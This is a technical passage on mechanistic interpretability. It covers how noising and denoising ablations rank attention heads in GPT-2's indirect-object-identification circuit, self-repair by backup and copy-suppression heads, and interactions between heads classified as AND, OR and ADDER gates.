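Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction in 129 such programs from the *InterpBench* (2024) repository, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where replacing a component's output changed the result.

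This happens because the Tracr compiler stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Effects can interact only where an operation combines the replaced variable with another that also differs between the inputs, for example when it compares two counts, and they add everywhere else.

A method that scores components one at a time can therefore find every circuit in these 99 programs and still fail on a language model, where a component's score changes with what else is ablated. Good results on compiled models show that a method works when the other ablations hardly matter. "Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes such evaluations as a minimum bar, not a full validation.

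The finding may not extend to the models that InterpBench offers, so interaction in them has to be measured separately. These 86 transformers were trained rather than compiled, 85 of them to follow the circuits of Tracr models and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit. The 85 Tracr-based models also have more heads than their compiled originals, and some of their heads are outside the circuit.

### Which heads each measure misses

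For the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table shows ten of the circuit's 26 heads. Their ranks are among all 144 heads in the model, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Rank | Denoising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 0.294 | 12 | 2.575 | 1 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.473 | 142 | 1.085 | 2 |
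| 10.0 | Name-mover | 0.378 | 10 | 0.821 | 3 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.113 | 20 | 0.481 | 4 |
| 9.0 | Backup name-mover | −0.024 | 128 | 0.076 | 12 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.249 | 144 | −1.614 | 144 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | 1 | −0.021 | 133 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 2 | 0.020 | 19 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 5 | 0.000 | 63 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 7 | 0.001 | 62 |

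The two lists share none of their top three heads. The top three are the three name-movers under denoising, and two S-inhibition heads and an induction head under noising.

Name-movers, the heads that copy the answer, look much weaker in the intact model. Head 9.9 has a denoising effect of 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 cancels most of it and leaves a noising effect of 0.294. For head 9.6, the interaction is larger than the denoising effect, so its noising effect has the opposite sign. A researcher who kept the 26 best heads by noising would exclude one of the three name-movers. Negative interaction also lowers the ranks of the four backup heads that behave most like name-movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0), from between 4 and 12 by denoising to between 15 and 128 by noising.

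Much of the masking of the name-movers comes from later components that respond to the ablation. In *Slaying the Hydra*, noising gave the name-movers a score of only 0.14 and the backup name-movers 0.74. When the researchers held downstream components at their clean values to stop them from responding, and averaged over different choices of which to hold, the name-movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

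Denoising misses some of the heads that act early. Noising places all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising places only 5.5 of them there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so these heads have nothing to operate on. The corrupted prompt also uses different names, so even if a restored signal directed the name-movers to the right position, they could not copy "Mary" from it.

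Medicine has cases with the same structure. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, describe acid reflux, which inflames the gullet and can lead to cancer there. In their simplified account, the inflammation is an essential step in the disease but heals once the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. An induction head's output similarly has no effect in a corrupted run. Ikram and VanderWeele argue that this kind of interaction is information about the mechanism rather than a statistical nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of attention heads.

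The negative name-movers are the exception, since they are harmful on both measures. The denoising effect also varied widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads.

The sign of the interaction also doesn't identify the components responsible, because the interaction term treats everything around a head as a single block. For three of the four masked backups (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), ablating all three name-movers changed the noising effect by less than 0.02, although a negative interaction seems to suggest that backups share a function with the name-movers and should matter more once those are ablated. Finding the specific components that a head interacts with takes a separate experiment.

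### Ablating 144 heads costs less than ablating 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated whole groups of heads on the clean prompt. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and lowered it less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the effect of ablating the other 118 heads changes sign, so that ablating them raises the logit difference once the circuit heads are ablated.

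Adding up the effects of single heads does not give the effect of ablating them as a group either. The 26 noising effects in the paper add up to 5.66, about a fifth more than the damage from ablating those heads together. The sum can also be too small. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891, but ablating both together lowered it by 1.107.

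### A corrupted run is not a reduced model

The group ablations are better evidence about reduced models than denoising is, because they replace only head outputs. Denoising starts from a corrupted run, where the changed prompt also changes the embeddings and the output of every MLP. A reduced model still receives the original prompt, so the name "Mary" is still available to copy.

Denoising also gives the head an advantage over running in a reduced model, because its clean output comes from a run in which every earlier component worked. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, since its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, the clean output of 9.9 already reflects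 the S-inhibition heads' signal, which 9.9 would lack in a reduced model without those heads.

A head's denoising and noising effects can differ greatly. In Wang and colleagues' appendix, head 9.9 had an effect of 0.36 inside the circuit when all heads outside it were ablated. That is close to its noising effect of 0.294 and far below its denoising effect of 2.575. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different replacement values and ablated different positions, but it doesn't support using a head's denoising effect to predict its effect in a reduced model.

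A head's effect in a partly ablated model can fall outside the range between its noising and denoising effects. Head 11.2, a backup name-mover, has a noising effect of −0.359 and a denoising effect of −0.361, so it appears to do the same harm whatever else is ablated. But its effect is +0.24 when only the three name-movers are ablated.

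## Why do some heads matter only after others are removed?

Head 11.2 is one of the eight backup name-movers in the IOI circuit. As a group, these heads matter more once the name-movers are ablated. Self-repair is the broader term for any downstream change that partly compensates for an ablation.

In the prompt about Mary and John, a head in layer 10 or 11 reads a residual stream that contains both the S-inhibition heads' signal and the name "Mary", which name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 have copied there. Ablating 9.6 and 9.9 removes the copied name but leaves the signal. A later head whose query depends on whether the copied name is present can then attend more to "Mary" and copy the name. The logit difference therefore falls by less than the name-movers had contributed, and also ablating the later head reduces it more than ablating that head in the intact model would.

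Some backups must work differently. All three name-movers are in layer 9 or 10, so ablating them leaves the input to layer 9 unchanged, and backups 9.0 and 9.7 write exactly what they wrote before. If the effect of either one grows, a later component must be responding differently to the same output.

### Early evidence, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues reported the first backups in 2022 and described them as the most surprising redundancy in the circuit. They identified these heads by ablating the name-movers and remeasuring direct effects. The experiment covered one task in one small model and did not establish why these heads started to copy "Mary". The researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups.

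In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one whole layer at a time by substituting its output on 15 other prompts, and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

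"The Hydra Effect" compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When attention layer 18 was ablated in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

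Other attention heads did only part of the compensating. A layer's direct effect was most closely linked to the later response at layer 23 of 32, where the response explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of that response came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

The model's developers trained it without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so they could not tell which heads were responsible.

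Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved to single heads and ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on other models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

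Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. It was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit a little. The amount of self-repair also varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit at all.

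Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair covers only a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. It leaves out most of what an S-inhibition or induction head does, since those heads act through later ones. Rushing and Nanda observe informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

### Four ways to make up a loss

The total effect of an ablation cannot show how a model compensated. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output that is the sum of a component's contribution x and a later component's response to it. In one version, the response always cancels x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is ablated. In the other, the response is zero while x is intact and replaces it in full when it is ablated. Ablating x has no total effect in either version, but the later component's direct effect rises from negative to zero in the first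 and from zero to positive in the second.

**A later head attends differently.** The later head's output changes because its input no longer contains what the ablated head wrote. Evidence for this would be that the later head attends more to the correct name and its direct effect rises from near zero. Holding its output at the value it has in the intact model should then remove the repair it supplied.

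Rushing and Nanda describe an experiment that supports this for the backup name-movers. The backups start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, so they respond to what is in the stream. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the name-movers' output, because it also removes everything that the other heads and MLPs wrote in between.

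The same paper offers a possible reason why such heads exist. Heads are never ablated during ordinary use, so a dedicated spare would seem to waste capacity. On the iterative inference hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that it is needed does it, leaving nothing for the later ones to do. In support, the backup name-movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with no ablation. If so, "backup" describes a head's behavior on the IOI task rather than its purpose in the model.

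**A suppressing head has less to suppress.** *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of a mistaken second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

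On an IOI prompt, the negative heads push down the correct name, here "Mary". Ablating the name-movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", and the negative heads subtract less. This shows up as a direct effect that is clearly negative in the intact model and moves towards zero after the ablation.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. They ablated the three name-movers, recorded the change in every later head's contribution to the logit difference, and divided the change in the negative heads' contribution by the total. The negative heads supplied 39% of the repair. A researcher who looked only for heads that start copying "Mary" would miss this part.

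**The final normalisation rescales what remains.** Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, because heads that contribute to the same prediction tend to write in similar directions. The divisor then shrinks to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else after the head responds, the change in a token's logit is

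Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.50, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. The logit difference is less sensitive to scale because it is a smaller number. If it is 3 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, it changes by 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45.

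A researcher can identify this mechanism by freezing every later head and MLP and recomputing only the normalisation. Freezing is unnecessary for last-layer heads in some models, such as Pythia. Each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel there, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads.

On average, they estimate, normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. (Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

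**Later components stop erasing the signal.** If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and lowers the logit by only 0.3. Copy suppression has the same structure, but here MLP neurons do the erasing. Such a neuron's direct effect is negative in the intact model and less negative after the ablation. The ablated head must also cause this change. If a third component drives both the head and the neuron, the neuron will keep subtracting after the head is ablated.

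Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons accounted for much of this repair at any one time. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one late head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. However, the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and largely cancelled out, so a short list of the most important ones makes repair look simpler than it is.

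### Removing three name-movers

In experiments published in July 2026, Gong and colleagues measured several of these changes on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used 96 prompts from a single template, repeated everything with four random samples of prompts, and ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after they ablated the three name-movers.

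| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name-movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name-movers had supplied almost as much as the whole model's score, yet ablating them lowered the score by only 0.28. The backups' contribution roughly tripled, which accounts for only about half of the repair. The other 133 heads together gained slightly more than the backups did. They include the two negative name-movers, so their gain fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that those two supply 39% of the repair. Everything in the table apart from the heads changed by only about −0.04 in total, so MLPs that stop erasing probably contributed little, although individual MLPs could have changed more and cancelled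 each other out.

Ablating the groups separately and together gives the interaction between them.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head damages | Damage when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone does slightly less damage than the sum of its heads' individual effects. Ablating both groups together does almost twice the damage of the sum, whereas for random sets of eleven heads the joint damage was about equal to the sum. The backups as a group have an effect of 0.30 in the intact model. Once the name-movers are ablated, ablating the backups too raises the damage from 0.28 to 1.30, an effect of 1.02, which is more than three times as large. The average effect of an individual backup rose less, from 0.046 to 0.102.

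The backup heads' average effect was 0.059 with one name-mover ablated and 0.083 with two. It also rose steadily as the researchers scaled down all three name-movers together, so the backups matter more even when the name-movers are only partly suppressed. The effects of randomly chosen heads did not grow under the same scaling.

Even with all eleven heads ablated, the logit difference was about 1.27, half its original value. Evidently, heads other than the documented name-movers and backups can also favour "Mary".

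### Can a ranking find the backups?

Gong and colleagues then tested whether a search could find the eight backups without a list of them. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranked the remaining 141 heads by how much their effects grew in size. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

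| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect with the name-movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in the size of the effect | 0.941 |

Ranking heads by their effect after the name-movers are ablated also favours heads that were already important before the ablation. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes those heads from the ranking.

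Although the AUC was 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. The list includes 133 other heads, so ranking just a few of them too high can push backups out of the top places. Some simpler measures did about as well or better. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the logit difference gave an AUC of 0.971, though this requires knowing the right and wrong answers. Ranking heads in the intact model by how strongly they attend to "Mary" gave 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name-movers gave 0.93. These last two measures use information that Gong and colleagues' proof about intact-model scores leaves out.

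Wang and colleagues had labelled the backups by ablating the name-movers, so a method that ablates the same heads might have an unfair advantage. To check, Gong and colleagues made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. Three were among the original eight backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ordinary single ablation.

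The result also depends on which heads are removed first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the model's output. Ablating these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the growth in the backups' effects is not a general response to damage. Ablating just one name-mover, however, was enough for the search to reach an AUC of 0.94.

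Normalisation could not explain the result either. When the researchers reran the ablated model with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the intact model, the backups kept 81% of their growth. The AUC rose to 0.983 because the average for the other heads fell below zero. In this experiment, rescaling mostly made the backups harder to distinguish from the other heads.

### Does the change in the backups carry the repair?

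A rise in a head's contribution could be a by-product of the repair rather than part of it. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name-movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The backups could still contribute but not respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response is part of the repair. The six backups in layers 10 and 11 must account for all of this loss, because the ablation could not have changed the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7.

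The loss of 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups gained in direct contribution. Part of the difference may come from the final normalisation, which still rescales a frozen output. Another part may come from further repair, since head 11.10 has less to suppress when there is less of "Mary" in the stream.

Freezing is a poor way to decide which heads are backups. The researchers repeated it with the top eight heads from each ranking.

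| Eight frozen heads | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by growth in effect | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by activity similar to the name-movers' | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the best standard intact-model score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

Freezing a set of heads with no documented backups caused more than twice the loss of freezing the backups. Copy suppression probably explains this. A negative name-mover frozen at its intact output keeps pushing "Mary" down at full strength after the name-movers have stopped pushing it up. Freezing the top eight heads by change in direct effect caused a loss of 1.62, and that set regularly included head 10.7. The test shows that a set of heads takes part in the repair, but not that those heads copy the name. The loss from freezing random heads varied a good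 deal between prompt samples, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

In another test, Gong and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside a small circuit and compared how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name-movers. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most after that loss cut the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after the loss cut the gap to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup. So a circuit can match the size of the full model's response without containing the heads that produced it.

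### Tests on other tasks and models

Researchers have listed backup heads only for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard for their other tests. After ablating a primary set, they froze the remaining heads one at a time at their intact outputs and counted the additional loss as the repair each head had supplied. They then checked whether heads whose effects had grown more also supplied more repair on a different set of prompts.

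They did this for four primary sets (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three types of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its average was 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was 0.204 for the name-movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. Growth in effect is related to repair more often than chance would suggest, but far too weakly to predict how much repair a particular head supplies.

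In the remaining test, eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, had to continue a random sequence of tokens that they had already seen once. The researchers ablated each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. Across the eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the same four with ten random heads.

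Random heads are a weak baseline because most heads matter little for any given task. Choosing the ten extra heads by conditional co-ablation did more damage than choosing the next strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. One of the standard scores from the intact model did slightly better on average, with 6.86 times the damage of random heads, compared with 6.70 for conditional co-ablation.

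The test also cannot separate backups from heads that were important from the start. It measures the total damage from ablating all fourteen heads, which includes any damage that ablating only the ten extra heads would cause. Showing that those ten compensated for the loss of the first four would require comparing the effect of ablating them in the intact model with the effect after the first four are removed.

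### Four heads that cannot respond to one another

Removing several heads together can do more damage than the sum of removing each one alone, even without any self-repair. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task. A passage stated a secret code, some text followed, and the model had to repeat the code when asked. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer attended strongly to the place where the code had appeared.

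| Heads ablated, all in the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |

Ablating the four heads one at a time gives accuracy losses that add up to 0.366, but ablating all four together lowered accuracy by 0.692. Three of the heads look almost dispensable when ablated alone, yet ablating all four left accuracy close to the 0.129 that remained after ablating all 16 heads in the layer.

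The ratio of joint to summed damage is about 1.9, the same as for the name-movers and their backups. But the cause must be different, because all four heads are in the same layer and ablating one can't change another's output. Freezing the surviving heads at their intact outputs would therefore make no difference. If the heads write overlapping information about the code, later layers may be able to recover it from whichever copies remain.

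Measuring accuracy may also exaggerate the interaction, because small, additive losses lower accuracy only when their sum is large enough to change the answer. Repeating the ablations while measuring the difference between the correct code's logit and the highest logit of any other code would show how much of the excess remains.

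## Why do some heads lose their effect when others are removed?

Many heads matter less when others are ablated because they work only as part of a chain. An induction head depends on the signal that a previous-token head writes, and that signal contributes little to the answer unless an induction head reads it. Ablating either head leaves the other with almost no effect, so ablating both does less damage than the two separate ablations added together. Backup heads, by contrast, matter more when the heads they can replace are ablated.

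### Chains of keys, values and queries

The IOI circuit has a link of each kind. Previous-token head 4.11 supplies part of the key that induction head 5.5 matches at "went". If 4.11 is ablated, the query of 5.5 has nothing to match, and the output of 5.5 carries little information about where John appeared before.

Next in the chain, S-inhibition head 8.6 uses its values to copy what the induction and duplicate-token heads wrote at the second "John". With those heads ablated, 8.6 could attend to the same position and still have nothing useful to copy. Finally, the output of 8.6 feeds into the query of name-mover head 9.9 and steers its attention away from "John".

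Without that signal, head 9.9 would probably attend to both names and copy both. It would still write to the residual stream, but it would raise the two names' logits by similar amounts, so its effect on the logit difference would fall towards zero. Its effect on the logit of "Mary" alone could remain positive, so whether a head loses its effect depends partly on the score used to measure it.

Suppose a circuit had only one head at each of these four stages, and scored 3 with all of them working and 0 otherwise. Ablating any one head would lower the score by 3 in the full circuit, but by 0 if another head had already been ablated. The four individual effects would sum to 12, four times the effect of ablating all the heads together.

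Ablating either head reduces the other's measured effect on the score by the same amount, but through different mechanisms. Ablating the reader leaves the supplier's output the same, but nothing uses it. Ablating the supplier changes the reader's output. Holding the reader at its intact output while ablating the supplier shows how much of the supplier's effect passes through that reader.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran a test of this kind on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model saw two images, each followed by a label, then a third image that matched one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the match and copy what followed it, which is what induction heads do. It reached 99.99% accuracy. The researchers then ablated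 the outputs of the first-layer heads while keeping the second-layer heads' attention patterns and values as they were in the intact model. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so by the end of training the first layer mattered almost entirely through its effect on the second.

Real chains usually have several heads at each stage. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. In such a network, ablating an earlier head can have no effect either because another earlier head can take its place or because a researcher has already ablated the later head that uses its output.

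This mixture of chained and interchangeable heads may explain why the damage from ablating each of the 26 IOI heads separately adds up to only about a fifth more than the damage from ablating them all together. If the 26 heads formed a single chain, the sum would be 26 times the joint damage, but interchangeable heads lower the sum relative to the joint damage.

### When a suppressing head has nothing to suppress

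Head 10.7 also depends on earlier components, but its effect in the intact model is negative because it lowers the logit of a name they already predict. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the earlier components favour "Mary" over "John" by an amount d, and that the head cancels a quarter of it. The head's effect on the logit difference is then −d/4.

| Earlier components favour | d | Effect of the suppressing head |
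|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | −0.5 |
| neither name | 0 | 0 |
| "John" | −2 | +0.5 |

Ablating the heads that supply the prediction moves the suppressing head from the first row towards the second. Its effect shrinks in size but rises in value, from −0.5 to 0, so the joint damage is greater than the sum of the separate damages. When a head loses its effect because another is ablated, the joint damage is therefore greater than the sum if that effect was harmful and less if it was helpful.

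The effect of head 10.7 changes sign only if the earlier components come to favour the wrong name, and removing the name-movers' signal does not ensure this. The change is more likely in Wang and colleagues' experiment with exchanged roles, in which the name-movers copied "John". If 10.7 works there as it does in ordinary text, it should lower the logit for "John" and so raise the logit difference. Testing this would require letting 10.7 respond to the new prediction in that run, then measuring how ablating it changes the logit difference.

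Denoising cannot provide the test because it restores the output that 10.7 computed in the clean run, when the earlier components favoured "Mary". That output lowers "Mary" whatever the corrupted run predicts, which may be why 10.7 is harmful under both noising and denoising. The combined effect of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit does change sign between the two, but those heads include neither of the two negative name-movers.

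Layer order also limits which signals a suppressing head can respond to. Head 10.7 can respond to the loss of name-movers 9.6 and 9.9, but not to the loss of 10.0, which works in parallel with it. The other negative name-mover, 11.10, can respond to the loss of 10.0.

### Sorting connections into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* classifies dependence by connection rather than by head. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to one later component. Cutting it corrupts the input to that later component but doesn't change what the first component sends to others.

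The paper illustrates its AND, OR and ADDER gates with a toy model in which two heads write fixed values and a later function reads their sum, x. If each head writes 1, the function max(0, x − 1) makes them an AND pair, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) makes them an OR pair. With max(0, x), their contributions add. The heads' outputs are the same in the first two cases, so the function that reads them determines which gate they form. Two heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, but they can still form an AND pair through a later component that reads both.

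The method searches for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. In a clean run, corrupting either input to an AND gate turns it off, so noising detects both inputs. In a corrupted run, restoring only one input leaves the gate off, so denoising misses both. For an OR gate, denoising detects both inputs and noising misses them. Both searches detect the inputs to an ADDER.

| Type of connection | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
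|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | no |
| OR | no | yes |
| ADDER | yes | yes |

(A search that removes connections one after another may still find one input of a gate that it should miss, and which one it finds depends on the order.)

The researchers checked the gate labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. The results matched the gate definitions. For AND gates, cutting two connections changed the output about as much as cutting one. For OR gates, cutting one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, cutting two had a much larger effect than cutting one.

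However, the labels depend on how large the two circuits are. If the noising circuit has many more connections than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and be labeled AND. To limit this, the researchers gave both circuits about the same number of connections. The labels still depend on a cutoff, so a connection that barely qualifies under noising and barely fails under denoising is labeled AND even if its two effects are almost equal. Each search also compares a connection with the rest of the model, not with one particular partner. The comparison can show that a connection interacts with something, but only the cutting test gives evidence about whether it interacts with the other inputs to its receiver.

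On IOI, the three types connected different kinds of components.

| Gate | Typical inputs | Examples | Distance between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | heads with different roles | previous-token and duplicate-token heads into an induction head; S-inhibition and induction heads into a name-mover | intermediate |
| OR | heads with the same role | several induction heads into an S-inhibition head; several S-inhibition heads into a backup name-mover | usually shortest |
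| ADDER | MLPs, and a mixture of early and late components | three name-movers into the final output | generally longest |

Most of this fits the chain from "went" to "Mary". The link from duplicate-token heads to induction heads is harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as detecting the repeated name in parallel. Aghilar and colleagues' only pair from these groups also behaved like an OR pair rather than an AND pair. The AND label and the OR result can both be true, since the label concerns the input to an induction head and the OR result concerns the final score. But the AND label isn't enough to show that an induction head needs both signals.

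The ADDER label for the name-movers is compatible with the evidence of backups, because heads' direct contributions to the logits can add almost exactly even when the total effects of the same heads interact strongly. Cutting only the connection from a name-mover to the output tests its direct effect, so the later heads do not respond as they do when a researcher ablates the whole head.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* then compares circuits from a combined search with circuits from noising or denoising alone. It uses three search methods: ACDC, which removes connections one by one; EAP, which estimates their effects from gradients; and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep. The tests cover IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

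Removing a circuit damaged the model more when the circuit came from the combined search than when it came from noising alone. This suggests that the combined search had found more of the interchangeable connections. Its circuits were also more consistent across 30 random seeds. Two 1,000-connection IOI circuits disagreed on an average of 21.8 fewer connections with ACDC, 4.7 fewer with EAP and 89.6 fewer with EdgePruning.

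The combined circuits generally reproduced the model's output no better than circuits from noising alone, though both did better than circuits from denoising alone. The exception was EAP, for which noising alone produced much worse circuits than the combined search. The researchers acknowledge that the similar scores make a practical advantage hard to demonstrate, and they present the contribution as mainly theoretical.

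ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects. The number of connections of each type in a circuit depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections. These proportions are therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of interaction is in GPT-2 small.

### Dependence in the jet classifier

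When ablating two heads together does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, one head may depend on the other. The score may also have a floor, so that the second ablation can lower it only a little further. Overlap is a third common explanation, but it reduces the joint damage only when both ablations do the same harm, for instance by disabling the same later step, so that the second adds little to the first. It does not apply to heads that can replace each other, as in an OR pair.

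Rai and Ganguly's particle-jet classifier has 16 heads in four layers, which makes it small enough to compare these explanations. The researchers ablated every pair from a set of six heads by setting their outputs to zero. They measured the damage as the drop in the logit difference between the two classes.

None of the three explanations fits the first-layer pair L0H1 and L0H2 well, because ablating both heads does 0.732 damage, no more than ablating L0H2 alone. Ablating L0H2 as well as L0H1 would have to repair about half of the damage from ablating L0H1. Dependence could remove the effect of L0H2, but it would not by itself make the head harmful. A floor would not restore the score either, and other pairs in the table lowered it by more than 2. All four same-layer pairs have this problem, and the simpler explanation is still that the ablation removed only one of the two heads.

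The pairs from different layers don't have this problem. Each later head's effect with L0H1 ablated is the damage from ablating both heads minus the damage from ablating L0H1 alone.

| Later head | Effect in the intact model | Effect with L0H1 ablated | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H3 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 29% |
| L1H0 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 42% |
| L1H1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 48% |
| L3H3 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 61% |

All four heads lose part of their effect, and none loses all of it. A floor is an unlikely cause, because it should make the more damaging pair fall further short of the sum of its heads' separate effects. Ablating L0H2 and L1H3 together did 2.250 of damage, almost exactly their sum of 2.230. Ablating L0H1 and L1H1 together did less damage, 1.841, but fell 0.309 short of their sum.

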